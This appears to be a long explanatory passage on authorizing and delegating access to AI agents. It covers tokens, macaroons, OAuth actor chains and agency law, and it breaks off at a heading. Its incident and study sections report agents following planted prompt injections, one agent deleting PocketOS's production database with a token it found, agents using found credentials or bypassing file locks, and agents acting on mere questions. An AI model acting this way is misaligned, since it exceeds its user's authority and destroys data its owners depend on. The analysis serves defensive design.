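Maya's company set the rule against contracts longer than six months, so translating her message would not reveal it. The Provable Authority protocol, the ChainIT design by Blackburn and colleagues, keeps such limits in a versioned record of who may act for the organisation, for what purpose, up to what amount and with whose approval. Software checks the current version before each transaction.

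In their worked example, a finance director called Jane can approve vendor payments up to $100,000, but needs a second approver above $25,000. She gives a purchasing AI agent much less: payments to approved cloud-services vendors, up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a month, with no right to pass the authority on. When a $3,800 invoice arrives, the AI agent writes out the exact transaction it proposes, including the payee, destination account and amount. Separate software then takes over:

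1. It checks the transaction against the authority record, the company's policies and current information about the vendor.
2. It reserves $3,800 of the monthly budget, so that another payment can't use the same money.
3. It issues a credential that works once, expires within seconds or minutes, and contains a hash of that exact transaction.
4. The payment system computes the hash itself from the instruction it received, and pays only if the two match.

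The reservation prevents payments that are each within the per-payment limit from exceeding the budget together. If $5,000 of the budget remains and two $4,000 proposals arrive at the same time, one succeeds and the other fails. A $50,000 payment to a new vendor needs approval from Jane and a second approver. Their approval covers only that payment and doesn't change the AI agent's own limits. If someone then changes the payment's bank account, the hash no longer matches and the approval doesn't apply.

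This could have stopped Maya's 12-month contract if the company had put the six-month rule in the record and included the contract length in the description of the transaction. It would have enforced her $200 limit only if she had made that limit part of the grant. Sharma and colleagues make the same distinction with the example of a company that caps spending at $500 per transaction. If the user says to pay $100, the cap doesn't entitle the AI agent to pay $499.

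Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't help when an authorized person falls for a false invoice or when a data source it relies on is wrong or late. They also report no trial results, so how well the protocol works in a real company is unknown.

### The cost of asking every time

When the rules don't settle a case, the software can ask the user. Hossain and colleagues tested how well people answer. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned them to four versions of an approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's stated limits.

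People approved 55.0% of the harmful requests when they saw an ordinary prompt with a short description. The figure fell to 43.3% when the screen also showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it added the original instruction and a full log. A fourth version, which combined the same facts into a statement of what the action would do, lowered it to 24.2%. The study was exploratory, and the gap between the last two versions could be due to chance. The median decision time also rose, from 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 33.2 with the fourth version. At that pace, forty requests a day would take Maya about 22 minutes, and she might still approve about a quarter of the harmful ones.

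Yan tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. In the preregistered study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action, a second saw only those a model had flagged, and a third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories.

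The third group, which set rules, chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so it still had to make most decisions through prompts. It approved 66.8% of the excessive actions it saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided everything and 46.1% in the group with the model. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the higher rate, because the people with rules saw fewer prompts than those who decided everything. Yan could not identify the cause, and did not assign everyone in the third group at random. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, which suggests that users may not notice when a permission screen protects them poorly.

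Both studies used short sessions with nothing real at stake, so they show how people decide before fatigue sets in. The evidence on longer use is less direct. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched to automatic approval, some of them to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines rather than growing trust. A product that treats repeated approvals as a preference and stops asking could therefore be learning from the user's least careful decisions.

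Pausing to ask seems to restrain the software. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the one product that stops to ask before continuing overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three. But the tests scored what the software did and did not measure how often a user would have said yes.

Prompts are better used for exceptions. South and colleagues suggest letting fixed rules handle routine requests and asking about unusual or sensitive ones, and *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. With the narrow token, Maya's assistant could buy $180 of paper without interrupting her. The token would not cover the $9,600 contract, so the assistant would have to prompt her, and the prompt should show the price and the 12-month term next to her original words.

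## Passing authority on to further agents

In the paper order, Maya's assistant passed the job to a purchasing AI agent. The order depended on three grants of access: the company gave Maya her account, Maya gave the assistant access, and the assistant gave the purchasing agent access. Developers divide work among agents this way because language models follow instructions better on small subtasks, as Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher explain in *CAPMAS* (2026). But if every agent in a chain receives all of the user's access, a mistake by any of them can affect every service the user can reach.

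### Narrowing at every step

The usual remedy is attenuation, which means narrowing a permission each time someone passes it on, so that it can shrink but never grow. Veski and colleagues put it as a rule that only privileges held by every participant should count. This is the overlap rule for a single grant, applied again at each step. Let U be what the purchasing system permits Maya. For the k-th AI agent in the chain, let Aₖ be what the company permits that AI agent and Tₖ what its token allows. The permission that remains after k steps is Eₖ:

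```text
E₀ = U
Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ ∩ Aₖ ∩ Tₖ
Eₙ = U ∩ (A₁ ∩ T₁) ∩ (A₂ ∩ T₂) ∩ … ∩ (Aₙ ∩ Tₙ)
```

An overlap can remove operations but can't add any, so each Eₖ lies inside the one before it and all of them lie inside U.

Suppose the company lets the purchasing AI agent place and cancel orders for stationery and nothing else. Both tokens carry the broad scope "orders", which removes nothing:

| Operation | Maya (U) | Assistant (A₁) | Purchasing AI agent (A₂) | Left at the end (E₂) |
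|---|---|---|---|---|
| $180 of paper, delivered once | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $180 of paper on a 12-month contract | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| a 12-month paper contract for $9,600 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| a $1,500 laptop | yes | yes | no | no |
| cancelling an existing paper order | yes | no | yes | no |
| $12,000 of furniture | no | yes | no | no |

The second step removes the laptop, which the assistant could have bought on its own. The $9,600 contract remains because no limit enforced in the chain excluded it. The assistant's instructions included Maya's $200 limit, and it could have requested a token with that limit, leaving only the two $180 orders. If the company had entered its six-month rule in the purchasing system, neither 12-month contract would have been in U, and no later step could have added them.

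The rule doesn't limit total spending. If the assistant splits the job among three AI agents and gives each a $200 limit, together they can spend $600 of the company's money. Preventing this requires a running total for the whole job. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and counted aggregate limits like this among the main unresolved gaps.

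### Earlier actors are for information only

When the purchasing AI agent exchanges the token it received for one that works at the purchasing system, the authorization server can record both AI agents in nested "act" fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://purchasing.company.example",
  "sub": "maya@company.example",
  "scope": "orders",
  "exp": 1796205600,
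  "act": {
    "sub": "purchasing-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "maya-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one using the token now, and the most deeply nested one acted first.

In RFC 8693, Jones and colleagues limit how a service may use this list. When deciding whether to allow a request, the service must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor, because earlier actors are "informational only". The purchasing system may refuse an order because the purchasing AI agent sent it, but not because the job came through Maya's assistant.

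The cancelled order in the table shows how the assistant can achieve through another AI agent what it could not do itself. The assistant may not cancel orders, so cancelling is not in E₂. But a service that follows the rule allows the request, because Maya and the purchasing AI agent may both cancel orders and the scope covers cancelling. To prevent this, the authorization server has to leave cancelling out of the new token during the exchange. If it fails to, the service may not correct the mistake later.

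The rule is still sensible, because the list may have gaps. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard doesn't define how to preserve and validate the path from one exchange to the next. A service that based access on the list could refuse a request with a complete history and accept one whose history a server had dropped.

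### Asking a server or narrowing the token directly

With token exchange, the assistant has to get a narrower token from the authorization server each time it passes on a job. This gives the company one place to apply its rules and cancel access, but every step needs a network call, and the work stops if the server is unreachable. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival type of token, objects that the holder of an OAuth token can't narrow it without the server, and that exchange leaves no record of the original delegation chain. The second objection is overstated, since nested "act" fields can record the chain, but the server doesn't have to include them.

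The best-known alternative is the macaroon, a token that its holder can restrict without contacting anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced it in *Macaroons* (2014), and most of them worked at Google. Each restriction is called a caveat. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. For Maya's order, the chain of signatures might look like this:

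```text
s0 = HMAC(secret key, "token 7391")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action = create order")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "total <= $200")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "deliveries = 1")
```

1. The purchasing system, which alone knows the secret key, computes s0 and s1. It gives the assistant the token's text and s1.
2. The assistant uses s1 as the key for its own caveat about the total, and the result, s2, as the key for the caveat about deliveries. It sends the purchasing AI agent the longer text and s3, but not s1 or s2.
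3. The purchasing AI agent presents the token with its order. The system recomputes all four signatures from the secret key, compares the last one with s3, and checks the order against every caveat.

To remove the limit on deliveries, the purchasing AI agent would need s2, which it never received and can't derive from s3. It could add a caveat reading "total <= $9,600", but this would have no effect, because the order must satisfy every caveat in the token. The assistant still has s1 and keeps its own wider access.

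A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, such as a company's fraud check. The main drawback, which Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge, is that only the service with the secret key can verify a macaroon, so a seller outside the company could not. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes Biscuit, a later format that uses public-key signatures and carries its rules in a small logic language, so a recipient can check the token locally. Veski and colleagues decided against Biscuit because its signatures take longer to compute and its tokens are larger.

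In their tests, narrowing a macaroon was 30 times faster than a token exchange, and the whole system made about half as many network calls. Services still ask the central server to verify each token, so the gains come only from passing access on. The design also assumes that the agents' own code is not malicious, even if the language model inside makes mistakes or follows hidden instructions.

Neither approach determines what the limits should be. Veski and colleagues' server first selects privileges by comparing the user's request with descriptions of those available, and this selection included every privilege the request needed in about 90% of test cases. In the rest, an AI agent would lack a permission its task required, and no later step could supply it.

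### A signed record of every handover

The draft standard *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) keeps the central server but makes the history harder to falsify. It proposes a "delegation_chain" field with one record for each handover between AI agents. Each record identifies who passed on access, who received it and when. It can also include the scope, a more detailed policy and a short description of the job. The authorization server must sign every record. The agent passing on access should sign too, so that the server can't invent a handover and the agent can't deny one.

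Before issuing the new token, the server checks that the old one is still valid, that it allows further delegation, and that the requested scope is no wider than the old token's. The server should also ask the user for approval when an AI agent is new to the chain, when the job passes to another organisation, or when the risk is high, such as in a financial transaction. Under this draft, Maya should have seen a screen naming the purchasing AI agent before it received a token, unless she had approved such handovers in advance.

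Liu and colleagues recommend a maximum of five handovers, partly to limit the size of request headers. Each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five could take up to 5 KB, and many web proxies accept only 8 KB of headers per request.

Their longest example shows that signatures can't establish whether the user approved the permissions being passed on. A user approves the words "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart". The assistant then gives a second AI agent permission for both cart and inventory operations, with a note in the token that this is an interpretation of "manage cart". The second AI agent passes on only the right to check the stock of one item. Every later handover is properly narrowed and signed, although the user never saw the word "inventory".

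The draft needs more work. Its test for whether neighbouring records connect compares the wrong ends, so a service that followed the text literally would reject the draft's own example. The draft covers only straight chains, not ones that split and rejoin. It is an individual proposal that expires on 8 December 2026, and Prasad and colleagues have a competing draft. In April, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found in *AI Identity* that no production-ready standard let every service trace a chain of several steps back to a person.

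### Chains that must start from someone with access

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, take the chain out of the token. Their framework, also from June 2026, keeps a live graph of users, AI agents and the delegations between them, and a service consults the graph at every request. They prove that an AI agent can get access to a resource only if three things are true at that moment:

- some human has the same permission for that resource;
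- an unbroken path of valid delegations leads from that human to the AI agent;
- the AI agent has an active session in a project or department that covers the resource.

In one example, a user called Alice delegates to a planning AI agent, which lets a second agent read a design document and a third change the code. The document contains a hidden instruction to push the code to production. The agent reading it may try to follow the instruction, but it cannot reach the code repository, so the attempt fails.

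In tests on a graph with about 786,000 relations, the median check took under 7 milliseconds. Adding the AI agents' data made the mean check 2.2 times as long, because a few checks were much slower.

Maya's $9,600 contract would pass all three conditions, since the system permits her to approve it. The theorem guarantees only that some human has the access an AI agent uses, and that human may not be the person whose job the agent is doing. If an AI agent works for both Alice and a colleague with less access, the theorem alone doesn't prevent it from using Alice's access on the colleague's job. Ibrahim and Li also let each organisation define which scopes count as narrower.

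### Crossing into another company

All of this is easier inside one company. Veski and colleagues assume a single network, and Ibrahim and Li assume a single zone of trust. But a purchasing AI agent may belong to an outside firm with its own authorization server.

Liu and colleagues describe how access would cross that boundary. Maya's assistant asks her company's server for a signed grant addressed to the other firm's server, and passes it to the outside AI agent. The AI agent presents the grant to its own firm's server, which checks the signature and the chain and issues a token for use there. This works only if the firms have already agreed to trust each other's signing keys, so an AI agent can't find a new supplier and immediately start dealing with it.

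Even with trusted keys, the two servers may not be able to tell whether a scope has narrowed. "Orders" at Maya's company might cover stationery, while the same word at the other firm covers everything in its catalogue. Otsuka and colleagues found that services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. Fully automatic comparison of detailed policies may be impossible, so Liu and colleagues allow the receiving server to rely on the sender's signature. The second company then has to trust the first company's claim that the scope has narrowed.

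A delegation chain that stays intact from the buyer's systems to the seller's would give the seller the kind of proof that South and colleagues want outsiders to have. It would also show the seller which AI agents the buyer uses and how they work together, which a company may prefer to keep from its competitors and suppliers.

### Withdrawing a grant, and tasks that outlast it

Cancelling one grant should cancel everything that depends on it. Under Liu and colleagues' draft, if Maya withdraws the assistant's access, the purchasing AI agent's token becomes invalid too. If the assistant withdraws only the purchasing agent's access, it keeps its own.

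A service may not learn of a cancellation in time. Suppose the purchasing AI agent receives a 15-minute token at 9:05, Maya cancels the authorization at 9:10, and the order arrives at 9:14. A service that relies only on the expiry time will accept the order. The draft permits this, and recommends token lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes to limit the delay. A service can eliminate the delay by asking the authorization server about each token in the chain, or shorten it by subscribing to cancellation notices. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a research design, checks every token for cancellation, from the last back to the first, at each verification, without relying on earlier results.

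South calls cancellation a critical and largely unsolved problem, especially for tokens like macaroons, because the issuer may not know who holds the narrowed copies. A macaroon can include a caveat requiring fresh proof that nobody has cancelled it, but then its holder needs a network connection again. South also suggests limiting how many operations a token allows. With a limit of one order, a late cancellation leaves the company with at most one unwanted order. None of these methods reverses an order the seller has already accepted.

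Some tasks are meant to continue after the user has gone. If Maya asks the assistant to order paper every month, it can keep renewing its access with a refresh token, which Jones and colleagues allow for such cases. At each renewal, the server can check whether Maya still works there and still has purchasing rights, but only if the company has programmed it to.

If Maya leaves and the company removes her permissions, Ibrahim and Li's framework would stop her assistant at its next request, because the delegation chain would no longer start from someone with access. This is safe, but the paper would stop arriving. South recommends against tying an AI agent's management to a single user's workflow, so that a company can transfer the agent to a new owner. Under the framework, Maya's successor would have to make a new delegation, limited by the successor's own permissions. If nobody needs the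 agent any more, South advises removing its identity and its entries in every access list, since an account that has only lost its active tokens can still be used to regain access.

### Who answers for a subagent

The law already has rules for people who pass on work they were given. US courts often consult the Restatement of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement's rule on subagents is § 3.15 (*Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006). The rule applies to persons, and a later section covers whether software can be a legal agent at all, so the first example uses a human agent. Suppose Maya hires a freelance buyer called Tom to order the paper.

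A subagent is a person whom a legal agent appoints to perform tasks that the legal agent has agreed to perform for the principal. The legal agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If Maya had the right to appoint Tom, he is her subagent and a legal agent of both her and the company. If he then orders the wrong paper, Maya is responsible to the company for his mistake. A clerk whom the company hired to help Maya would not be her subagent, because she did not appoint the clerk.

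Maya may appoint Tom only if she has actual or apparent authority to do so, but the company need not have mentioned subagents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a case in which authority to hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport, because these were "proper, usual, and necessary" to the job. Hiring a freelancer is less clearly a usual part of ordering office paper.

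The purchasing AI agent fits the rule poorly. If the company installed it for all staff, it resembles the clerk. If Maya's assistant found it in a public directory, it resembles Tom, except that the assistant appointed it, and the assistant can't be responsible to anyone. Somebody would then have to decide whether Maya, the company or the assistant's maker was responsible, and even a perfect delegation record would not settle that. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) asks when an AI agent should be allowed to appoint another, and whether the second should report only to the first or also to the human. If the purchasing AI agent reported the 12-month term only to the assistant, Maya might not hear of it until the second delivery.

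### Passing on a power that company policy denied

Company policy forbids Maya to sign contracts longer than six months. Legally, she can't give Tom actual authority to sign one for the company, because actual authority depends on what the company communicated, and the company told her not to sign such contracts. The American Law Institute also lists a duty to act only within actual authority (§ 8.09), so she would breach that duty by telling Tom to sign.

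The purchasing system lets Maya pass the power on, and she did so unintentionally in the paper order. Her account can accept contracts of any length, so a token for "orders" allows this too. Every check for attenuation succeeds, because the purchasing AI agent has no permission that Maya's account lacks. Attenuation keeps each permission within the limits of the one before it, but it can't correct a first permission that was broader than the person's authority.

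Legal authority can also grow partway along a chain. Because Tom is the company's legal agent as well as Maya's, the company can tell him directly that he may sign contracts for $50,000, five times Maya's limit. To do the same with tokens, the company would have to start a new chain from someone who has that permission.

Actual authority and a token's access also end differently. When a principal revokes actual authority, the revocation takes effect once the legal agent has notice (§ 3.10). If the company dismisses Maya in person at noon, her authority ends then, even if her assistant's token works until 12:10. If an administrator disables her account at noon and nobody tells her, the token may fail at once while her actual authority continues.

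The largest difference between a token chain and agency law is in how they treat the seller. A token chain only has to show what each participant may do. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* stresses that agency law also has to protect outsiders such as the seller, who could otherwise never rely on a legal agent. A company can therefore owe money on a contract it had forbidden its employee to sign, if the company's own conduct gave the seller good reason to believe the employee could sign it.

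## Valid credentials used for purposes nobody approved

Maya's paper order passed every permission check although nobody had approved it. Programmers encountered this problem long before AI agents existed. Hardy named it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

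### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute. The company kept it in a directory called SYSX. The billing records were lost in five steps:

1. Tymshare's programmers made the compiler record which features of the language people used. It saved these statistics in SYSX, in a file called STAT.
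2. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a licence to write any file in SYSX.
3. The company also kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file called BILL.
4. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

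The user did not have permission to change the billing file, so a direct attempt would have failed. But the operating system checked the compiler's permission, not the user's. The compiler had both permissions and no way to indicate that it was writing the statistics under its own and the debugging output under the user's.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the name BILL, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two permissions to use, but some programs needed more than two, and the system also had permissions for things other than files.

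Hardy's remedy is the capability, a single item that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and a user who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the output file with the request. A user who isn't allowed to write to BILL has no capability for it, so the request fails without any check on file names. Hardy's employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system on this principle, but the argument doesn't depend on that product.

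The cancelled order in the previous section has the same structure, with Maya's assistant in the user's position and the purchasing AI agent in the compiler's.

### Instructions planted by a stranger

The compiler treated the user's text only as a file name. An AI agent reads emails, web pages and documents written by people it has no reason to trust, and its language model receives them as text alongside the user's request. Nothing in that text reliably marks which words are the user's instructions and which are only material to read.

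OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security risks, includes "identity and privilege abuse" in its top ten for AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues note that the list offers mitigations but no authorization controls that a developer could implement directly. The problem is difficult partly because an agent can misuse its access for quite different reasons. An outsider may steer it, it may misread the user, or it may find and use a credential nobody gave it.

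A stranger can steer an AI agent by planting an instruction, usually called a prompt injection, in something the agent will read. The stranger needs no password because the agent is already logged in as the user.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how much ordinary permission limits help by running six small open-weight models through 9,468 trials of database tasks on nine database systems. One task was to summarize five customer support notes, one of which contained an instruction to delete data. In some trials, the agent used a "least-privilege" account, set up according to the database maker's advice on giving an application only the access it needs. On most systems, this account could delete individual records but not whole tables.

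On four of the systems, the restricted account hardly reduced the loss of original records. Between a third and slightly more than half of that loss came from deletions that the planted instruction had requested. Kaya and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the first results, so it is exploratory. The account was narrow for an application, which sometimes has to delete records, but far too broad for writing a summary. Applying Hardy's remedy to the task would mean using a read-only account, which would have blocked all of those deletions whatever the model did.

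The remedy can't block misuse that needs only the permissions the task requires, a limit the compiler story doesn't show. If Maya asks her assistant to read suppliers' emails and answer them, it needs permission to read and to send. A planted instruction to forward one supplier's prices to another uses exactly those permissions. Blocking it requires a rule about who may receive what, or a record of where the content came from, as in the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built.

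Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers on controlling what AI agents do. In one, a system that checks each action against a policy before it runs reduced attackers' success from 74.6% to zero under a strict policy. Rashidi found that all the enforcement systems in the review assume the policy's author is honest, and that none deals with errors in the policy. Lists of forbidden commands seem especially weak. Another paper in the review tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass.

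### Binance's internal AI tool

An outsider can also steer an AI tool from a computer that already has access to it. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, quotes the exchange's own report at length, and it describes this sequence:

- In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, "Engineer A", clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a tool for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.
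- In September, "Engineer B" downloaded a coding assignment during a fake job interview. It contained malicious software.
- On 20 October, the attackers used an internal AI tool through B's computer to compromise the computers of A and a third engineer, C. On A's computer they found a token that permitted the holder to deploy software.
- On 29 October, they logged in to C's computer, used A's stolen credentials to deploy their own software, and ran a script that sent funds out of Binance's wallets.

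The first transfers in the Binance theft took four minutes. According to Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), unauthorized transfers continued for nearly four hours, and Binance had to build new procedures for revoking authorizations during the theft. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied the accusation.

Commentators disagree about how much AI had to do with the theft. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames "vibe coding", or letting AI write software, because the engineer in June was trying to install an AI coding tool. But the engineer actually installed a fake Homebrew, and Binance replaced that computer months before the theft. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, opens by saying that the attackers used the internal AI tool to take control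 of the wallets. Her chronology supports a smaller role for the tool. The attackers used it to gain access to two engineers' computers, and nine days later they emptied the wallets with stolen credentials and a script.

Ori Segal, who runs a security company, takes a middle position in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He considers only the use of the victim's own AI tool new, and says of the other steps, "None of it required a model." His view seems to fit the published sequence best. The AI tool was one step in the attack, and nothing published shows that the attackers needed it to reach the two computers.

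Neither Muncaster nor Reuters reports what access the tool had, so it is unclear what kind of failure this was. If the tool had its own access to other engineers' computers and acted for anyone using B's computer, it was a confused deputy. If it worked only with B's permissions, the attackers were using a stolen login through the tool. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits the first explanation but does not prove it.

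Screening documents for planted instructions would probably not have helped, because the attackers could give the tool commands as Engineer B. A token naming both B and the tool would have recorded B as the person responsible. Limiting the tool to B's computer would have blocked this route to the other two. Running the interview assignment on a disposable virtual machine, as Segal recommends, would also have blocked it, because the attackers would not have had access to B's computer.

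Tying A's token to a key on A's computer would have stopped the attackers from using a copy of the token on C's computer. But they also controlled A's computer and could have worked from there. Requiring a second person to approve new software near the wallets would have been a stronger barrier, if the approval came from a device the attackers had not compromised.

### When the AI agent misreads the user

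An AI agent can also do damage when no outsider is involved. In one task, Kaya and colleagues gave agents a list of the five tables that an application used and asked them to tidy up the database by removing anything else. The list left out a backup copy of the orders, and the agents often deleted it. They also deleted it in another task, when asked to free up disk space. Across all trials with default settings, 215 of the 392 permanent losses involved only this backup.

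The instruction to remove anything else literally covered the backup, but few owners would want to lose their only spare copy. In other trials, the AI agent acted in the wrong place. In 23 of the 57 losses on the database system Valkey, a command meant to empty the test data emptied the live data instead, because every new connection started there.

Agents sometimes make changes when the user has only asked a question. A user who asks why a page is slow has not authorized the agent to rewrite it. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three recent models in coding sessions where the user asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, treated these questions as instructions about twice as often as the model with the next-highest rate.

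Narrower permissions help when the AI agent's mistake involves a type of operation the task never needs. In Kaya and colleagues' trials, the restricted account eliminated the loss of original records on Valkey, but on several other systems it mainly protected the backup copy. Narrower permissions cannot help when the agent performs the right type of operation on the wrong record. Better login security and defences against planted text don't prevent these mistakes, because the user did send the request.

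Being able to undo an action protects against more of these mistakes. The database system Cassandra takes a snapshot by default before it empties or drops a table, and none of its 432 trials with default settings ended in permanent loss. The rate of permanent loss was 15% for MySQL and SQLite. MySQL's rate is probably too high, because the researchers had cleared a log that might have allowed recovery on a real server. But undo works only for data the company controls.

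### The PocketOS deletion

An AI agent can hold a working credential without being allowed to use it. A neighbour who comes to water the plants and finds the car keys in a drawer can start the car, but finding the keys doesn't give the neighbour permission to drive it. The bearer tokens described earlier also work for whoever holds them, so the service usually can't distinguish a token the user gave the agent from one the agent found.

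In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, using a token created for another purpose. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, gives the company's account. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when a credential failed to match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted deletions. A single request removed the volume that held the live database and its backups, which Crane says took nine seconds.

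The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Customers arrived the next morning to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the AI agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands, which Crane presents as a safety rule it ignored. But that rule was about git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and didn't mention storage volumes. A broader rule might have helped, though it would still have depended on the model to follow it.

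Railway replied in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion request carried a valid token, so Railway's system treated it like any other automated request. Railway recovered the data, and it also keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. It already delayed such deletions by 48 hours when they were made on its website, but direct requests from software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both. Tom's Hardware read the post as Railway accepting some of the blame.

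Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to do this, so every token was "effectively root", with unrestricted access. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious, and Crane's token had the broadest access possible. The ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists can be limited to a workspace, project or environment, but he mentions limits on particular operations only for applications that users approve through OAuth. A token restricted to the test environment should have prevented the deletion, but one for managing the live service's domains might still have permitted it. Crane's complaint is therefore partly right even if Railway's account is accurate.

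Keeping the file where the AI agent could not read it would have helped, as would using tokens that expire within minutes. Crane also wants deletions to require a confirmation that an AI agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to the owner. Several of the safeguards from earlier sections would not have helped. Narrowing the AI agent's own credential has no effect once it uses a different one, and a refusal may even prompt it to look for one. A delegation token that named the AI agent would have gone unused.

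Kaya and colleagues compare the incident with two others in which AI agents deleted live databases, at SaaStr in July 2025 and DataTalks.Club in February 2026. In all three, the instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach.

### How often AI agents use a credential they find

When a service accepts any valid token, only the AI agent's own restraint stops it from using one it finds. In September 2026, Surapani and colleagues described tests of authorization as underdeveloped. Two studies from November have since measured this behaviour directly.

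Lim and Neo wanted test sessions that a model would not recognize as tests. They took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one at a natural point, and had another AI model continue it by writing the user's messages and the results of the AI agent's actions. They ran three models through three scenarios each, for 900 sessions. A judge model compared the sessions with other real ones and picked the continuations as real 42% of the time, against 43% for the originals. The models voiced suspicion that they were in a test in only five sessions.

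In one scenario, the user asks the AI agent to upload code and request a review. The service rejects the agent's credential, but a nearby file contains a valid one belonging to a named colleague. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, most often with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If an upload had succeeded, it would have carried the colleague's name, much as the paper order carried Maya's.

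Kaya and colleagues placed an administrator's credential in a database table and gave the AI agents restricted accounts. The agents read and used the credential in 24 of 4,032 trials (0.6%), mostly after the database had refused a request. The rate was low partly because the agents seldom came across the credential. In trials where the model saw it, Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of 70 and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34.

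These counts come from an analysis that Kaya and colleagues added later. In the one task they designed to test this behaviour, no AI agent found the credential in 288 trials. In 127 trials, the AI agents guessed at administrator accounts instead, and the database rejected every attempt. The models were also much smaller than the ones most companies use, so the rates may not apply to stronger models. Lim and Neo tested stronger models and found lower rates, but in a different scenario, so the two studies don't show that stronger models are safer.

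*SudoBench* (2026), another recent test, supports having conventional software enforce every refusal that a program can check, and concludes that training must still reduce the models' failures on authorized requests. Unless a credential is tied to its rightful holder, a database that refuses guessed passwords will still accept a correct one that the AI agent found in a table.

Written prohibitions work better on some models than others. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the AI agent needs to change a locked file and can either report the problem or bypass the lock. When the researchers added an explicit rule against bypassing such protections to the project's instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3 continued.

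## Actual authority: what the user allowed

Lim and Neo added a written rule against bypassing a lock to their test projects. A rule like that leaves little doubt about what the user allowed, even if the AI agent breaks it. Most instructions leave more unstated. Maya wrote "at most $200" but didn't mention contract length, delivery dates or who else might handle the order. Agency law has a test for what such an instruction permits, but courts developed it for people.

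### The test for a human legal agent

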